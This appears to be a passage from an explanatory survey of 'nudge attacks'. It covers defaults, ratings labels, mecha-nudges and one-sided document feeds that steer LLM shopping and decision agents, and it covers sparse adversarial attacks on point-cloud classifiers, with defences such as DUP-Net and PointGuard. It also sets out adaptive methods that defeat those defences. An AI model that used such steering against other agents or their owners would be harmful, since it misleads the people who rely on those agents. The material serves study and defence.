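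The models differed widely, which the averages do not show. With high reasoning, the share of Gemini 3.5 Flash agents that kept the default fell from 84 to 48 per cent, which is no higher than chance. High reasoning had less effect on the smaller Gemini model. The stronger effect of the label came mainly from the small models. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, went from 91 to 99 per cent, but GPT-5.4 showed no such increase.

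One reason is that the large models had little room for an increase. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the labelled product every time, with or without reasoning. The two opposite effects therefore appear mostly in different models. Halimeh and colleagues treat the pattern by model size as tentative because they had not predicted it.

### When following a nudge is an error

An agent that follows a default or a rating hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Shops often preselect the option that most customers want, and a product with satisfied customers is more likely to be good. A nudge that carries information like this can change which answer is right, whereas a nudge attack on a classifier leaves the right answer unchanged, so a new answer is an error.

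The objection is strong for the customer satisfaction label. The two products were similar and the user had stated no preference, so choosing the one with happier customers was sensible. The objection also applies to the ABxLab experiments, which tested 17 agents in more than 80,000 shopping runs and varied prices and ratings as well as nudges. A good shopping agent should take lower prices and better ratings into account.

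It applies to the basket game too. The default was the basket with the most prizes, so it was usually a good choice. Three of the models in the table always ended up with it and earned an average of 179.5 points, less than five points below the best possible strategy's average. People were more sceptical of the default and earned 174.9. That difference is too small to be statistically reliable, but the models clearly did not lose points by following the default.

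Cherep and colleagues answer the objection by separating good defaults from bad ones. In some games the default basket was the best, while in others a different basket was worth more, for instance because it held fewer prizes but more of the valuable kind. Most of the models accepted the default outright in nearly all games of both types. If they had been using the default as evidence, one might expect them to accept bad defaults less often.

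This comparison is weaker than it looks because a player has to accept or decline before uncovering any numbers, so nobody can see whether an offer is good. People also accepted good and bad defaults equally often, though they accepted both less often than most models did. The only visible clue is the value of the prizes. The basket with the most prizes is almost certainly the best if all prizes are worth about the same, but the total number of prizes is little help if one is worth far more than the others. A better test would be whether agents become more sceptical as the values grow more unequal.

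Late suggestions, which come after the player has picked a basket, provide better evidence. Cherep and colleagues found that all the models sometimes switched to a basket that was worth less. But the player has seen only one number from the new basket, so a switch that loses points may still have been reasonable. If each A is worth 19 points, a basket with eight As is worth at least 152 points, slightly more than the average basket. If each A is worth 1 point, the same basket is guaranteed to be worth only 8. An agent that switches equally readily in both cases makes an error it could have avoided using the information on the screen.

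The strongest evidence comes from the test with cheaper information, because the player can see what the highlighted prize is worth before paying to uncover anything. People were less likely to start with that prize when it was a poor one to investigate, and in those cases every model started with it more often than people did. The lower price complicates the comparison, since cheap information can be worth buying even about a less valuable prize. Still, the models adjusted less than people did to how useful the information was.

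In the web shop, the researchers had assigned the preselected products at random, so the preselection carried no information. The agents couldn't know this, and nothing in the prompt made either product wrong, so keeping the default 92 per cent of the time was not a measurable error. But a dishonest shop could preselect whichever product earns it the most, and an agent that usually keeps the default would usually buy it.

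### Mecha-nudges

The nudges in these experiments were designed for people. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, ask whether sellers have started to adapt their pages to AI agents instead. They define a mecha-nudge as a change in how choices are presented that systematically influences AI agents without making the decision materially harder for people. For example, a seller might add "high customer satisfaction" to a listing. The phrase adds very little for a person already looking at the reviews, but it may sway an agent.

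One way to measure such changes is by usable information, meaning the information that a particular kind of reader can extract. Encrypting an English sentence doesn't destroy its information, but it makes the sentence useless to a translator who lacks the key. The same page can therefore contain different amounts of usable information for people and for machines.

In their formal version, a designer looks for a change τ to a page X that gives machines as much usable information as possible about the decision the designer wants them to make. The change must also satisfy this constraint:

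I_H(τ(X) → Y_H) ≥ I_H(X → Y_H) − ε

I_H is the information people can use, Y_H is the decision the designer wants people to make, and ε is the loss the designer will accept. If ε is zero, the new page must give people at least as much usable information as the old one. For example, turning a web page into plain text might help an agent but would break the constraint if people found the text harder to use.

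Frey and Ethayarajh then analysed more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. They first had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, decide for each listing whether to select it or pass. Next they trained a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict these decisions, once with the text of the listing and once without it. They did this separately for listings created before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The usable information in a listing is the improvement in the prediction:

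log₂ p(decision, given the listing) − log₂ p(decision, without the listing)

Suppose "select" and "pass" are equally common, so the model gives each a probability of 0.5 without the listing. If the listing raises the probability of the actual decision to 0.80, it provides 0.68 bits of usable information, and at 0.88 it provides 0.82 bits. The difference of 0.14 bits is about what Frey and Ethayarajh found on Etsy, where listings created after ChatGPT's release contained 0.143 bits more usable information than earlier ones, over 40 per cent of the largest possible increase.

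More usable information makes an agent's decisions more predictable, but it doesn't necessarily make the agent buy more. A listing scores equally well whether it makes the agent certain to select it or certain to reject it. The word "junk" made decisions more predictable, although GPT-5-mini selected only 27 per cent of the listings that contained it. "Cheery" made decisions less predictable, and removing it from the listings that contained it raised their usable information from about 0.18 to 0.75 bits. The increase on Etsy therefore doesn't show that sellers have learned how to make agents choose their products.

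The researchers ruled out some other explanations. Sellers may have used chatbots to write their listings, which could make the text easier for machines to predict. But when the researchers had GPT-5-mini rephrase old listings, usable information rose by only 0.018 bits. They found no similar increase in usable information in prescription drug labels, which specialists write to fixed templates, so a general change over time is less likely. Controlling for price, ratings and review counts reduced the increase to 0.117 bits. In a separate study with people, they found little or no change in the information people could use, as the definition requires.

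This doesn't prove that sellers changed their listings because of AI agents, and Frey and Ethayarajh say that their estimate is not causal. Much else about the marketplace may have changed since ChatGPT's release in 2022. The data is also a snapshot from November 2025, so the listings from before the release had all survived for at least three years and may differ from those that disappeared.

The timing of the increase is another difficulty. Usable information jumped right after ChatGPT's release, declined over the following year and rose again after October 2024, when ChatGPT gained a search function that could read live listings. The second rise fits the idea that sellers adapted to agents, but the first is harder to explain this way because ChatGPT could not yet read live listings and sellers had hardly any time to learn what it tended to choose. Frey and Ethayarajh suggest that some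 sellers copied others or wrote for machines by accident. Their definition allows for this because it does not require intent to influence an agent.

### One-sided feeds

An agent's decision can also depend on which documents it reads beforehand. *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults* (2026) tested this with a simulated social feed, where an agent scrolled through ten screens of posts before making a decision. The posts were ordinary opinions, but the researcher controlled which ones the agent saw and in what order. The experiment comprised 2,785 runs with four open models. In the clearest case, a one-sided feed raised the share of agents that made a particular choice from 5 to 100 per cent. One-sided feeds did not change decisions that a model already strongly favoured. Two defences, a balanced feed and a notice about the ranking, reduced the effect but did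 not eliminate it.

In October 2026, Usman (2026) published a new version of the study, *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, with more models and stricter tests. The agents now made six decisions about remote work, such as whether a company should require office attendance. Each decision had three options, from most office-based to most remote. Usman compared agents that had read 45 documents in favour of offices with agents that had read 45 in favour of remote work.

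Some open models were easy to sway. Granite 4, for example, moved one full step on the three-option scale when deciding on attendance, while LFM2.5 hardly moved on the same decision. The order of the documents had no effect on its own, so the influence came from which documents the agent saw. In three versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the largest average shift was 0.4 of a step, and no effect was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

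The two defences also look weaker in the new version. Usman told the agents that an untrusted system had picked the documents and might have overrepresented one viewpoint. Across seven models, this warning reduced the effect by an average of 0.025 of a step, which is indistinguishable from zero. It reduced the effect by 0.175 for OLMo 3 but slightly increased it for some other models. This is a bad sign for an untested proposal by Halimeh and colleagues, who suggest that shops could tag defaults and customer ratings so that agents can discount them.

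Balancing the documents, so that the agent sees as much from one side as from the other, prevents one-sided influence by design. Agents that read a balanced set still decided differently from agents that read nothing, by an average of 0.12 to 0.48 of a step depending on the model. Reading arguments on both sides can be a good reason to change one's mind, so this difference is not necessarily a flaw.

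The evidence comes from a single topic and artificial documents, and nobody independently checked that the arguments on the two sides were equally persuasive. The objection about defaults also applies here, because an agent that reads 45 arguments for working in an office and none against has some reason to favour the office. The error comes more from whoever selected the documents than from the model, unless the agent has information showing that the selection is biased and still follows it.

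### Which cases are nudge attacks

All of these changes take place while the model is in use, so the first condition always holds. The other two separate the cases.

| Change | Few elements altered? | Chosen for their effect on the model? | Nudge attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight change to every pixel | No | Yes | No |
| A few pixels or a small patch, found by search | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A few synonyms, found by search | Yes | Yes | Yes |
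| Rewritten product page | Usually not | Often | Usually not |
| Default or label designed for people | Yes | No | No |
| Default or label selected by testing it on agents | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it doesn't change the right answer |
| Changes to Etsy listings | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Feed of 45 one-sided documents | No | No, for their viewpoint | No |

Preselecting a product changes very little of a web page, perhaps one setting and a few pixels. Choice-architecture nudges like this share a name with nudge attacks, and both produce a large effect from a small change. But most choice-architecture nudges fall outside the definition because nobody studied the model to find the elements its output depends on. Halimeh and colleagues, for example, used the same defaults and labels on every model because these were known to work on people.

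A shop could carry out a nudge attack on AI agents without any knowledge of machine learning. Online shops commonly show different versions of a page to different visitors and keep the one that sells best. If the visitors are agents, this test becomes a slow query-based attack, with each purchase serving as a query. A shop that used it to sell an agent's owner a worse product would be carrying out a nudge attack, even if it thought of the test as marketing.

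## Defences and how much they guarantee

Filters delete points that look out of place in a point cloud, and adversarial training trains a model on attacked inputs. Both can make nudge attacks fail more often, but a better attack may still succeed. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. For point clouds, the proofs cover only changes to a small number of points or short movements.

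### Removing suspicious points

Zhao and colleagues tested a simple filter on PointNet with ModelNet10. The filter centres the point cloud and deletes the points farthest from the centre. It reduced the success rate of ten-point attacks from 38 to about 20 per cent, and of 150-point attacks from 82 to about 70 per cent. Deleting more points added less and less protection and lowered accuracy on unaltered shapes, probably because the farthest points are often real parts of the object, such as the feet of a table.

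Zhao and colleagues called this filter a strawman. It misses any point the attacker moves inwards. They expected such filters to do worse on raw LiDAR scans, where stray points are normal and can hide the altered ones.

DUP-Net, the defence by Zhou and colleagues, compares each point with its neighbours instead. For each point i, it computes dᵢ, the average distance to the k nearest points. It then takes the mean d̄ and standard deviation σ of these values over the whole cloud, and keeps the point only if

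dᵢ < d̄ + α · σ

Zhou and colleagues set k to 2 and α to 1.1. In an invented cloud where d̄ is 0.04 and σ is 0.02, the threshold is 0.062. A point whose two nearest neighbours are 0.03 and 0.05 away has an average distance of 0.04, so the filter keeps it. If an attacker moves a point at least 0.3 away from all the others, its average distance is at least 0.3, and the filter deletes it.

An upsampling network then turns the remaining points into a denser, more even cloud that follows the object's surface. This fills gaps and may smooth out changes too small for the filter to catch. The table shows PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40, in per cent. Random removal deletes 500 points regardless of their position.

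| Input | No defence | Random removal | Outlier removal only | DUP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.3 | 83.0 | 86.5 | 86.3 |
| Points shifted | 0.7 | 64.7 | 81.4 | 84.5 |
| Three small objects added | 2.7 | 92.4 | not reported | 68.4 |
| 200 points deleted | 39.1 | 35.1 | 36.8 | 43.7 |

DUP-Net almost cancelled the effect of the attack that shifts points, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered shapes by two percentage points. It helped much less against deleting points, which leaves no outliers to remove. It did worse than random removal against added objects, because the points of a small object are close together and don't look like outliers. Random removal scored higher on those attacked shapes than on unaltered ones, so the two scores probably come from different test shapes.

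A filter can also make a network less accurate. When Zhou and colleagues tested DGCNN on shifted clouds made against PointNet, it classified 91.2 per cent of them correctly without a defence and 40.7 per cent with their defence, DUP-Net, in front of it. They concluded that DUP-Net suits only attacks made against the network it protects. But an operator can't tell in advance which network an attacker will use to make the attack.

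Naderi and Bajić describe several other filters. One deletes the points with the largest gradients, on the assumption that they were altered. However, a large gradient can also mark a point the model needs to recognise the object. Another filter, IF-Defense, removes outliers, estimates the object's surface and moves the remaining points towards it.

### An attacker who knows the defence

The 84.5 per cent accuracy in the table applies to an attacker unaware of DUP-Net, because Zhou and colleagues computed the altered clouds against PointNet alone. They argued that a better-informed attacker would struggle to bypass outlier removal. The filter either keeps a point or deletes it, so the attacker has no gradient to follow through that step.

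Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, found a way around this. Their attack runs the filter at each step and treats the list of surviving points as fixed, so that the attacker can compute a gradient through the upsampling network and the classifier. The attacker then moves the surviving points slightly and runs the filter again. The attack reduced the accuracy of PointNet with DUP-Net from 84.5 per cent to zero.

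The new attack had to move the points further, with an average L2 distance of 1.62 instead of 0.77, but if that movement is spread evenly over 1,024 points, each point moves only about 0.05. A standard gradient attack that changed each coordinate by at most 0.01 also reduced the defended network's accuracy to 5.4 per cent, and changes this small create hardly any outliers.

These are dense attacks, so they don't show how many points a nudge attacker would need to defeat DUP-Net. But the filter's rule suggests that an attacker could get past the first stage by moving three points to the same distant spot. With k at 2, all three survive because each has two close neighbours. The attacker would still have to find a spot where the three points change the answer after upsampling. They could search for one without gradients by using the query-based nudge attack to submit each candidate to the whole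 system, including the filter.

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. If a defence is tested without one, the result partly reflects the attacker's ignorance of the defence, which real attackers can overcome. Keeping the model secret is also weak protection, because the regression by Naderi and colleagues can identify vulnerable points from the shape alone.

### Training on attacked inputs

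Adversarial training changes the model instead of the input. It looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over r in S of J(θ, x + r, y) ]

The inner maximum is an attack that finds, for each training example x with label y, the perturbation r in the permitted set S that raises the loss J the most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on these attacked examples. To train against nudges, a developer would define S as all changes to at most, say, ten points.

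The main drawback of adversarial training is the extra computation, because every training step includes an attack. If the attack takes seven gradient steps, as in Sun and colleagues' version, training needs about eight times as many passes through the network. Accuracy on unaltered inputs also tends to fall. Sun and colleagues' adversarially trained PointNet classified 80.5 per cent of unaltered shapes correctly, while the ordinary PointNet in their DUP-Net test reached 88.3 per cent.

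They also tested adversarial training with different ways of pooling the points. The figures in this table are PointNet's accuracy in per cent, and the attack could change each coordinate by up to 0.05.

| Pooling | Unaltered shapes | Attacked shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 80.5 | 16.1 |
| Sum | 76.3 | 25.1 |
| Median | 84.6 | 7.5 |

Median pooling did worst here, although it had done best in Tan and Kotthaus's one-point test, with an attack success rate of only 0.9 per cent. The comparison is loose because the two groups trained their networks differently, but the difference in results fits the mathematics, since shifting every value by a small amount shifts the median by the same amount.

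Sun and colleagues then replaced the fixed pooling with DeepSym, which sorts each feature's values and passes them through trainable layers. With it, the adversarially trained PointNet reached 47.0 per cent accuracy under attack, 28.5 percentage points more than with max pooling. That result also applies to dense attacks and is not an estimate of accuracy when an attacker can move ten points any distance.

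Training against one kind of perturbation gives little reason to expect robustness to others. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) trained ten point-cloud networks with and without an extra objective that rewards similar outputs for differently perturbed versions of the same shape. Robustness improved mainly against corruptions that resembled the perturbations used in training. The corruptions were random rather than adversarial, but developers worried about nudge attacks should probably include nudges in training.

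Researchers have done this for images. The two sparse-trained CIFAR-10 models compared earlier, sAT and sTRADES, kept about 35 and 58 per cent accuracy against 20-pixel attacks. Using fewer attack steps during training saves computation, but Zhong and colleagues report that it reduced sAT's accuracy under attack from 36.2 per cent to zero, and that of sTRADES from 61.7 to 31.0 per cent. Even with their smoother loss, the full attack still accounts for much of the computation needed to train against sparse changes.

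### Voting over random subsamples

*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) describes a defence with a proven limit on what an attacker can do. The defence draws many random subsamples from a point cloud, usually of 16 points each, has a classifier label each one, and picks the most common label. An attacker who alters a few points can influence only the subsamples that contain at least one of them.

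If a cloud has n points, the attacker moves r of them and each subsample has k points, the share of possible subsamples that contain a moved point is

1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n. In the worst case, every affected subsample had voted for the winner and now votes for the runner-up. Each such switch takes one vote from the winner and gives one to the runner-up, so the lead shrinks by two votes. The winner is therefore safe if its lead, as a share of all votes, exceeds twice the share of affected subsamples. The table gives the values for a cloud of 1,024 points and subsamples of 16.

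| Altered points | Share of subsamples affected | Lead needed if the points move | Lead needed if the points disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 14.6% | 29.3% | 14.6% |
| 43 | 49.9% | 99.8% | 49.9% |
| 150 | 92.2% | impossible | 92.2% |

Suppose "monitor" gets 62 per cent of the votes and "table" 25 per cent. If an attacker moves ten points, "monitor" can fall no lower than 47.4 per cent and "table" can rise no higher than 39.6 per cent, so the answer is still "monitor" wherever they go. With 150 moved points, the winner would need an impossible lead of 184 percentage points, so the bound certifies nothing. Even a unanimous vote can certify no more than 43 moved points. Deletions are easier to withstand because a deleted point takes votes from the winner without giving any to the runner-up.

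Liu and colleagues proved that this bound is the best possible without assumptions about the classifier. But a real classifier may give a subsample the same label even if one of its points has moved, so an attack can fail even on a cloud without a certificate.

Smaller subsamples extend the guarantee but make classification harder. With four points per subsample, 150 moved points affect only 47 per cent of subsamples, so a lead of 94 per cent would be enough. But the classifier would have to recognise nearly every object from four points, and classification is difficult even with 16. *EPiC* (2023), a later paper on classifying partial clouds, reproduced the method with DGCNN. It reports 80.5 per cent accuracy on individual subsamples after 7,500 passes through the training data, and an overall accuracy well below that of competing methods.

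The usual measure of such a defence is certified accuracy, the share of test clouds that it classifies correctly and for which the proof covers the given number of altered points. With 30 moved points, PointGuard's certified accuracy on ModelNet40 was 69.7 per cent, while an existing attack reduced an undefended PointNet's accuracy to zero. These clouds had 2,048 points, so 30 points were about the same share of a cloud as 15 would be in the earlier experiments.

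PointGuard also compares well with DUP-Net when an attacker deletes points. Its certified accuracy was 73.4, 64.3 and 53.5 per cent with 50, 100 and 150 points deleted. In Zhou and colleagues' test, DUP-Net's accuracy was 73.9, 64.3 and 54.4 per cent. DUP-Net's figures come from one attack and might be lower under a stronger one, whereas PointGuard's are lower limits that hold for every choice of deleted points.

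The guarantee is not quite certain, because nobody can classify every possible subsample. Liu and colleagues instead drew 10,000 per cloud and estimated the vote shares with 99.99 per cent confidence. This sampling also takes a lot of computation. A LiDAR that scans ten times a second would require 100,000 classifications a second for each object, although each uses only 16 points.

### Other certificates

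Randomized smoothing, an older certified defence from image classification, adds random noise to every coordinate many times and takes a vote among the resulting predictions. Its guarantee covers only perturbations up to a certain L2 length, so it is poorly suited to nudges. In ModelNet40, a point can move up to 3.46 units, from one corner of the permitted cube to the opposite one. To cover 30 such moves, the certificate would need an L2 radius of 3.46 × √30, or about 19. Liu and colleagues found that randomized smoothing had zero certified accuracy at 30 points.

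PointCert, from 2023, also takes a vote but divides the points into fixed groups according to their coordinates. Moving a point changes at most the group it leaves and the group it joins. With 100 groups, ten moved points can therefore change at most 20 votes, and a lead of more than 40 votes is safe. This takes 100 classifications instead of 10,000, and the proof is deterministic. However, the required lead is larger than PointGuard's 29.3 per cent, and each group contains only about ten points when the cloud has 1,024.

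*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) describes FreqCert, a method that certifies robustness when every point may move, but only by a small distance. FreqCert connects neighbouring points into a network and computes patterns over it that range from smooth to rapidly varying. It sorts the points into overlapping slices according to the pattern in which each point is most prominent, classifies each slice and takes a vote. A small movement changes a point's place in this ordering only gradually, which limits how many slices it can disturb. But movements can also change a slice's label without changing which points are in it, so the guarantee requires a classifier that tolerates small movements.

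For images, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, avoid voting because they think it takes too much computation. They observe that natural data fills only small regions of the space of possible inputs, and use this to derive conditions under which a classifier can resist changes of any size to a few pixels. Their classifier, Box-NN, improved on the best previous certificates for handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. Both datasets contain simple greyscale images, so the result may not extend to photographs or LiDAR scans.

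### Is a limit on altered points the right guarantee?

PointGuard's guarantee covers attacks that move a limited number of points any distance, which matches the definition of a nudge attack almost exactly. Researchers disagree about how useful this kind of guarantee is. Zhou, Wang and Chen object that such certificates miss attacks that shift many points slightly. Sun and colleagues write that certified methods often provide only a lower bound on robustness, and that this isn't helpful in real-world contexts. *ModelNet40-E* (2025), a paper presenting a benchmark for noisy point clouds, argues that natural corruptions such as sensor noise and occlusion probably matter more for deployed systems than attacks do.

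The first objection is correct but applies to every certificate. FreqCert covers a slight shift of all the points, but not a large shift of one point. A developer has to decide which of these changes an attacker can make. For a LiDAR, a limit on how many points the attacker can change is probably more realistic than a limit on how far each point can move.

The size of the limit is a bigger problem. Current spoofing devices can affect hundreds or thousands of points, but the certificate covers at most 43 moved points out of 1,024. The limit is even lower for objects that return fewer points. If a distant pedestrian returns only 100 points, one moved point affects 16 per cent of the subsamples and four affect 51 per cent, so even a unanimous vote can certify no more than three moved points. The certificate therefore doesn't cover an attack that erases nearly all of the pedestrian's points.

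Sun and colleagues' objection seems too strong. A lower bound is useful when the attacker is limited to a few changes, and it still holds when somebody finds a better attack, whereas DUP-Net's accuracy collapsed. But it would be misleading to say that PointGuard protects cars against LiDAR spoofing in general.

### Checks outside the model

Defences can also compare a LiDAR scan with data from a second sensor or with earlier scans. If a camera shows a pedestrian where the LiDAR shows a post, the two conflict however many points the attacker moved. Such checks can therefore catch removal attacks and injected walls as well as nudges, and they may also catch ordinary faults.

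The benefit of using two sensors depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose an attack makes the LiDAR's classifier wrong 20 per cent of the time, and the camera's classifier is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, both are wrong 1 per cent of the time. But fog or darkness can make the camera fail more often, and an attacker can wait for those conditions.

The system also needs a rule for when the two classifiers disagree. In the same example, exactly one of them is wrong in 23 per cent of cases. If the car always trusts the LiDAR in a disagreement, it gains nothing from the camera, and if it always brakes, it is safer for the pedestrian but an attacker can stop it at will. Comparing scans over time raises a similar problem, because a car that waits for several scans before accepting a new label resists brief attacks but may react later to a real pedestrian.

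Outside checks probably protect vehicles better than a certificate for the classifier does, because most practical LiDAR attacks exceed the certificate's limit. But the evidence for these checks is less exact. Sato and colleagues doubt that extra sensors are enough, and the motion-sensor check by Nagata and colleagues doesn't apply to labels. The checks need adaptive testing just as much, because an attacker who knows how the system combines its sensors can target that rule.

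A spam filter or malware detector may have no second sensor, because the attacker controls the whole file and every check reads the same bytes. A proof about the model is more useful there, provided that something other than the proof limits the attacker to a small number of changes.

### How to judge a robustness claim

A claim that a model resists nudge attacks should state how many points the attacker may alter, preferably as a share of the input and with results for several such budgets. It should also state how far each point may move, because "robust to ten altered points" is a much weaker claim if each point can move only 0.05 than if it can move anywhere. A result for one kind of change can also reverse under another, as with median pooling.

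With the farthest-point filter in place, the ten-point attack on PointNet succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. For comparison, moving ten random points without a filter changed PointNet's answer for 18 per cent of the shapes in the larger collection. The attack might therefore have contributed little to the remaining successes, or some might be errors that the filter caused by deleting real parts of the object. Zhao and colleagues did not test random noise or unattacked shapes in a way that would separate these causes.

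The test should also include both gradient and query attacks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that, against models trained with sAT and sTRADES, the gradient attack used in their training left 75 to 84 per cent of images correctly classified, while Sparse-RS, which ignores gradients, left only 35 to 61 per cent. On these models, the effect of a pixel change predicted from the gradient was negatively correlated with the real effect, so following the gradient was counterproductive. On XCiT, the ImageNet transformer, the better gradient attack was stronger than Sparse-RS, leaving 30.5 per cent of images correctly classified compared with 40.3 per cent.

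*Sparse-PGD* (2024) introduced Sparse-AutoAttack, a combined test for images that includes both kinds of attack for this reason. A comparable test for point clouds would run both versions of the nudge attack, and stronger searches such as Tan and Kotthaus's, against the complete system with its filter on.
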